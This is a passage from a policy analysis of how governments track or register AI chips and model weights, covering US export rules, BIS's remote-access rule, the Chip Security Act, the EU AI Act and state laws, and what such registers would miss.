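Electronic checks on a chip's location rely on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal's round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore and can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost twice as far away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, unless he extracts the chip's key and installs it on a computer in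 Singapore. A late reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a congested network causes the same delay.

The June version would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and current user and to compel companies to supply the information. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman also wants random or short-notice inspections, since "periodic" ones may give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The point is sound, and governments already accept 24 hours' notice for many IAEA visits.

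This version has two other gaps. It imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy untracked chips there and ship them out, unless manufacturers add tracking to all their chips. It also applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. Chips already abroad would therefore be covered only if they moved or changed hands, which smugglers would be unlikely to report.

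The public would not normally see the record, because the June version applies the same secrecy rule as for export licences.

According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill directs the department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. This suggests that inventory monitoring alone may still be enough. As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text, so it is unclear whether reporting suspected diversion will be mandatory.

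### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did on a different gap, Chinese companies renting chips in other countries. BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

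The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

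Only two of its main duties are reporting duties:

| Duty | Does the company have to report to BIS? |
|---|---|
| Get a licence for a data centre that rents too much to restricted companies | No, but the application informs BIS |
| Get a licence for the five countries | No, but the application informs BIS |
| Report shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries, which need no licence | Yes, every month |
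| Declare that a data centre serves only a product or content recommendation system, which is exempt | Yes, to use the exemption |
| Check the data centre's customers and keep records | No |
| Warn the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence | No |

The monthly reports come closest to a transfer register. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they include the companies and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its score, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the next month, far sooner than an Arms Trade Treaty report. But the article's list doesn't mention serial numbers. If police in China found an Nvidia chip, BIS could not use the reports to tell which shipment it came from.

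To qualify for the exemption, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes a contradiction in the rule, which exempts recommendation systems but implies in its introduction that data centres already serving them will need a licence after 90 days.

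BIS also encourages, but does not require, companies that may have broken an older rule to report themselves. That rule applies, for example, to chips exported on behalf of a restricted company that will use more than half of a data centre's capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court might infer from this history that BIS needed a new law.

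Malaysia may soon provide figures to compare with BIS's records. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If BIS's records showed 10,000 chips going to a Malaysian data centre that declared only 7,000, investigators could start by looking for the other 3,000.

### A data centre with a foreign customer

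Suppose that a company in Belmark buys 2,000 H200 chips for its data centre. It then rents some of them to a company from Corvia, which in this example is under a US arms embargo. Each chip scores about 15,800 points:

| Event | Register of owners and locations | Register that also records rentals | BIS's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmark company buys 2,000 chips | New owner, in Belmark | The same | Supplier checks the data centre's customers |
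| It rents out 600 chips (9.5 million points) | No change | Corvian company uses 600 | No licence needed |
| It rents out 300 more (14.2 million in total) | No change | Corvian company uses 900 | Licence needed |

A register of owners would be accurate throughout, but Corvia would not appear in it. The chips would also pass the location checks, because they stay in Belmark while the customer uses them over the internet. The register would still be of some use to BIS because it would show which data centres have enough chips to exceed the limit, so officials would know whom to ask about their customers.

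BIS treats the second rental as a transfer even though nothing moves, so the data centre needs permission before the rental starts. If the centre doesn't apply, BIS may never learn of it. Neither reporting duty covers the rental, since the data centre is not American-owned and the customer isn't running a recommendation system.

The Corvian company could instead rent 600 chips from each of two separate data centres. It would then have 1,200 chips, totalling 19 million points, with neither centre over the limit. The rule counts centres together only if they are linked, for instance by sharing work. A register of rentals would show the total if both centres reported the customer under the same name.

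The Corvian company might also use a middleman in a third country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement still applies if a company elsewhere rents the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. But a rental register would list the middleman as the user. To find the Corvian company, someone would have to ask what the middleman does with the chips, which the register doesn't record.

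### Whether a register would work, and at what price

The chip industry's main objection is that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the Act, recalls Nvidia's own staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

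On 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits, Eastland reports. Tracking is therefore feasible when the customer cooperates, but a smuggler can block the software. Location checks built into the hardware might be harder to defeat. The June version of the Act doesn't order the department to require such checks, but it doesn't forbid them.

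If smugglers block the software, the chip stops replying, which can itself be a warning sign. But chips also stop replying when their lawful owners store or repair them. Suppose that a company has exported 100,000 chips, that smugglers have 500 of them and block the software on them all, and that 2 per cent of the others are offline in a given month. Then 2,490 chips would fail the check, and about four in five of those would not have been smuggled. Investigators could do better by looking for clusters, such as 400 chips from one shipment that all stopped replying in the same week.

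BIS would need staff to follow up. Convergence Analysis predicted that a global register would quickly reduce smuggling, but also said that BIS was severely underfunded and that only Congress could give it more money. Grunewald and Fist argue that better enforcement could pay for itself through fines. That may be true over several years, but BIS would have to hire investigators before it could collect fines.

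A register raises fewer privacy problems for individuals than for companies. The June version covers only products designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would not list the owners of gaming computers, even though some gaming chips can train AI models. For companies, a register could reveal their plans to competitors, and it would show the US government where foreign firms keep their equipment. Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object to this as surveillance. BIS would also have to explain how its rules fit with foreign laws that restrict the movement of data. Keeping the register confidential would protect trade secrets, but it would not reassure allies that distrust the US government.

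A register could also create new security risks. A complete list of data centres and their chips would help thieves and saboteurs, and hackers might attack the tracking software itself. The June version doesn't direct the department to require remote shut-off switches or any feature that would seriously weaken a chip's security, so a hacker who broke into the tracking system could learn where chips are but not turn them off. An inventory by auditors avoids the software risk, but if they visit twice a year, chips removed just after one visit could go unnoticed until the next.

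Opponents also worry about lost sales. Townhall argues that the Chip Security Act and its companion bills would add cost and uncertainty, and might lead foreign customers to build on another country's technology. A register doesn't itself block sales, and honest buyers already give exporters much of the information. The greater risk is that these buyers would see tracking as a sign that Washington might cut them off later. The June version lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, harm national security and leave a problem with untracked foreign chips that other export powers can't solve. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

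## Reporting the transfer of AI models

A chip register depends on a chip being in only one place at a time. If a data centre sells a chip, it no longer has it, and if a smuggler takes one, an auditor finds an empty slot. An AI model, however, consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a developer that sends someone a copy of the weights still has the original.

Suppose a developer in Ardonia has a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection can send a copy to a data centre in Belmark in about 13 minutes. The data centre then makes five more copies for its own machines, bringing the total to seven, including the original. An auditor who found all seven could not tell whether an eighth had gone to Corvia, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

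A model's weights can't carry a lasting serial number. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file, and if the seller and the buyer get the same fingerprint, they almost certainly have the same file. But changing one weight in a trillion changes the fingerprint, so a thief could alter a stolen copy to keep it from matching the original. Buyers also often train a model further for their own purposes, so a register would need a rule on how much a copy can change before it counts as a new model.

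### Four ways to pass on a model

The UN experts' test of 1991, whether control has passed to a foreign recipient, is hard to apply to weights because the sender and the recipient can both end up in control:

| Event | Do the weights move? | Who could report it | What they could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the weights | Yes, but the seller keeps a copy | Seller and buyer | Recipients, and copies the contract allows |
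| Open release | Yes, to anyone who downloads them | Developer or hosting site | Releases and downloads |
| Access through an online service | No | Developer or cloud company | Customers and amount of use |
| Theft | Yes | Developer, if it notices | Known incidents |

A sale is the easiest transfer to check. Both companies have signed a contract, so officials could compare their reports as they would for the sale of a tank. The comparison would cover only the first copy unless the buyer also reported the copies it made later.

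An open release needs only one entry in a register, but nobody can list everyone who holds the model afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen family of open models has passed a billion downloads, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That figure doesn't give the number of holders or copies, because one user may download a model many times, and a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Other developers also build on open models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think model is based on a Qwen model, and a register of releases would show that connection only if someone reported it.

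With online access, a customer sends questions to the developer's computers and receives answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the leading American models' weights stay in the United States while people around the world use the models. Under the 1991 test, this is a service, not a transfer. Distillation is harder to classify. A rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives the rival's model some of the original's abilities even though no file leaves the developer.

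The theft of a model is clearly a transfer, but the thief won't report it and the developer may not know about it. A rise in reported thefts could therefore mean that developers have become better at detecting them.

### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024 BIS proposed regular reports from the companies building the most powerful models. The text in the Federal Register (2024) applied to any American company or person that did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

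- train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- acquire or build a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, with fast connections between its machines

A cluster at the speed threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the other threshold. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

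A notice due on 15 April would have covered everything planned until 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. These confirmations resemble the nil report in the UN Register, but only companies that had already reported something would have had to file them.

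BIS's questions had to cover safety tests, security, and the "ownership and possession" of the weights. Officials could have inferred some transfers from the answers. If a developer said in spring that it alone held its weights and in summer that a cloud company in Belmark held them too, someone must have sent a copy in between. But the proposal didn't require a report when the copy was sent, so BIS might not have learned of a 13-minute transfer until months later. The rule usually wouldn't have covered the Belmark company, which left nobody to confirm the developer's account.

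The reports would have been restricted because the Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on, bars publication of such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed that other companies report as well. Chipmakers would report large purchases, data centres their chips, and developers the hardware they had used. BIS could then have spotted a large cluster whose owner reported no training. The comment also proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading. Both proposals would have made it harder to hide a training run, but none of the comment's five recommendations would have required companies to report who received copies of the finished model.

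BIS had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The only comparable data collected under the order came from a compulsory survey that BIS had sent to developers a year earlier.

### The control on exporting weights

A week before Trump took office, BIS had imposed its first export control on model weights, as part of a wider rule on AI chips. Anyone who wanted to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad would need a licence. "Closed" here means that the developer has not published the weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the main tests:

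- The developer must have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model, including any later training.
- The control doesn't cover published weights.
- It doesn't cover a closed model trained with fewer calculations than the largest published one.

Under the last test, the control would have covered fewer closed models as open models grew, and one large open release could have exempted a whole group of them. Suppose that the largest open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would then have needed no licence, even if better methods had made it much more capable than the open one.

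The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. A Chinese company would have needed a licence to transfer such a model to another company in China, according to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). BIS probably would not have learned of that transfer unless one of the companies reported it.

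Licence applications would have given BIS a partial list of who wanted to send which models to whom, but no such list was ever created. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The text stayed in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented chips (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

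BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China set conditions on those sales. According to the National Law Review, one was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. This promise restricts transfers but gives BIS no report to check.

### When the government called access an export

The weights control would not have covered online access, which lets foreigners use a model without its weights leaving the country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to cover such access by letter, ordering Anthropic, an American developer, to get a licence before making its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't screen out foreigners at short notice and shut both models off for everyone. Officials had reportedly heard of a way around the safeguards that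 could help users carry out cyberattacks. On 18 June House members of both parties wrote to ask why the government had imposed the restrictions and whether rival companies should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation.

The order conflicted with BIS's own advice. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the user received no technology or source code. The government's best argument is that a rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version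 that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. That is a strong reply on the wording of the present rules, but distillation could still be harmful, and Congress may need to change the law to cover it.

On 26 June Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos without a licence, and Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards. An annex to the letter named the partners, which gave the government a list of approved recipients for one model. Like a licence, the list recorded who was allowed to use the model but not whether they used it. On the same day, Mondaq reports, another developer launched its new models with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Governments can evidently get customer lists from AI companies. But these lists came from private negotiations, with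 no common format or regular updates, and nothing about the Anthropic order appeared in the Federal Register.

### What the EU and American states ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a public register of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU, if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify unreported models as posing a systemic risk.

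This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list, and it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has published one.

Training a model triggers the notification, so if a French developer notifies a model and later sells the weights to a company in Brazil, the Act doesn't require a second notice naming the buyer. Developers must keep documents describing how they distribute a model, and the Commission can ask for them. It may also consider a model's reach, such as whether at least 10,000 business users in the EU have registered for it. The Commission can therefore find out that a model is available for download or has many customers, but it has no routine way to learn who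 they are.

California's frontier AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a powerful new model and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The state would therefore not normally hear about a theft that harmed no one, which is the kind a foreign intelligence service would prefer.

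The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was broader on this point. It counted the theft or accidental release of weights as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, and gave developers 72 hours to report it. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. These rules could produce a partial record of thefts, but they don't cover lawful sales of weights.

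### Models, customers or military contracts

A government that wanted to go further could register the models themselves, the largest customers, or contracts with armed forces:

| What to register | Typical entry | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Developer, training calculations, release date, whether the public can download the weights | Who uses the model |
| Large customers | Customer, parent company, country, amount of use | Customers of resellers, and anyone running a downloaded model |
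| Military contracts | Defence ministry, supplier, purpose, value | Secret contracts, downloaded models, and models a ministry builds itself |

A register of models would be the cheapest, because few companies train models this large and they already announce most of them. It would give each model an agreed name that other reports could use, though it would not record transfers. Without an agreed name, a developer might report selling "a language model" to Belmark, which would be about as uninformative as Russia reporting 12 aircraft for Vietnam without naming the type.

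A register of large customers would more closely resemble the exporters' reports in the UN Register. Developers already have the figures, since they bill customers for use. But as with rented chips, a Corvian company could buy through a reseller in Belmark to hide its identity, or spread its use over several developers to stay below the reporting limit.

Military contracts for AI models are close to what arms registers were originally meant to cover, and governments can publish them. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department announced awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That figure is the most the department may spend on each award, and it doesn't show what the department received. A register entry for a model would also go out of date faster than one for a tank. If Belmark's army signs a three-year contract for online access, the supplier may replace the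 model several times while the entry Corvia sees stays the same.

Importers would have good reason to object here, as Estonia and its neighbours did in 1925. The National Law Review cites Stanford's AI Index, which credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35. No other country had more than eight. An international register of military AI contracts would expose nearly every army that bought from these suppliers, but it would show little about the American and Chinese armies, which can buy at home.

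### Whether publication would help thieves

The main argument against publishing any of this is that the list could guide an attack. If an entry named every data centre that holds a copy of a model, thieves could look for the one with the weakest security. Rivals would learn what a company is planning if its training runs were announced six months ahead. BIS itself called the information it wanted in 2024 "extremely sensitive". Transparency and security conflict more for model weights than for tanks, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the owner can't get the model back.

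Supporters of publication can answer that governments could publish the data late or only as totals. Delay protects training plans well, since they lose most of their commercial value once the model is on sale, but it protects storage sites poorly because a company may use the same data centre for years.

Publishing only totals does little to conceal each company's figures when few companies report, as with European spyware licences. Suppose a published total shows that three developers have 90 government customers between them, and two of them say publicly that they have 40 and 30. Readers can then work out that the third has 20. A breakdown by country would reveal even more. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of safety incidents that gives totals without names. If only one serious incident occurs in a year, readers may still guess which company it concerns.

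The security argument is much weaker for basic facts about released models, which their developers advertise, and for the government's own orders. Foreign customers lost access to Fable and Mythos on 12 June, but the letter containing the order became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. The letter didn't say which military or intelligence uses the models made possible, so publishing it immediately would have given thieves very little. Those customers would have learned what the government had ordered and which legal powers it claimed.
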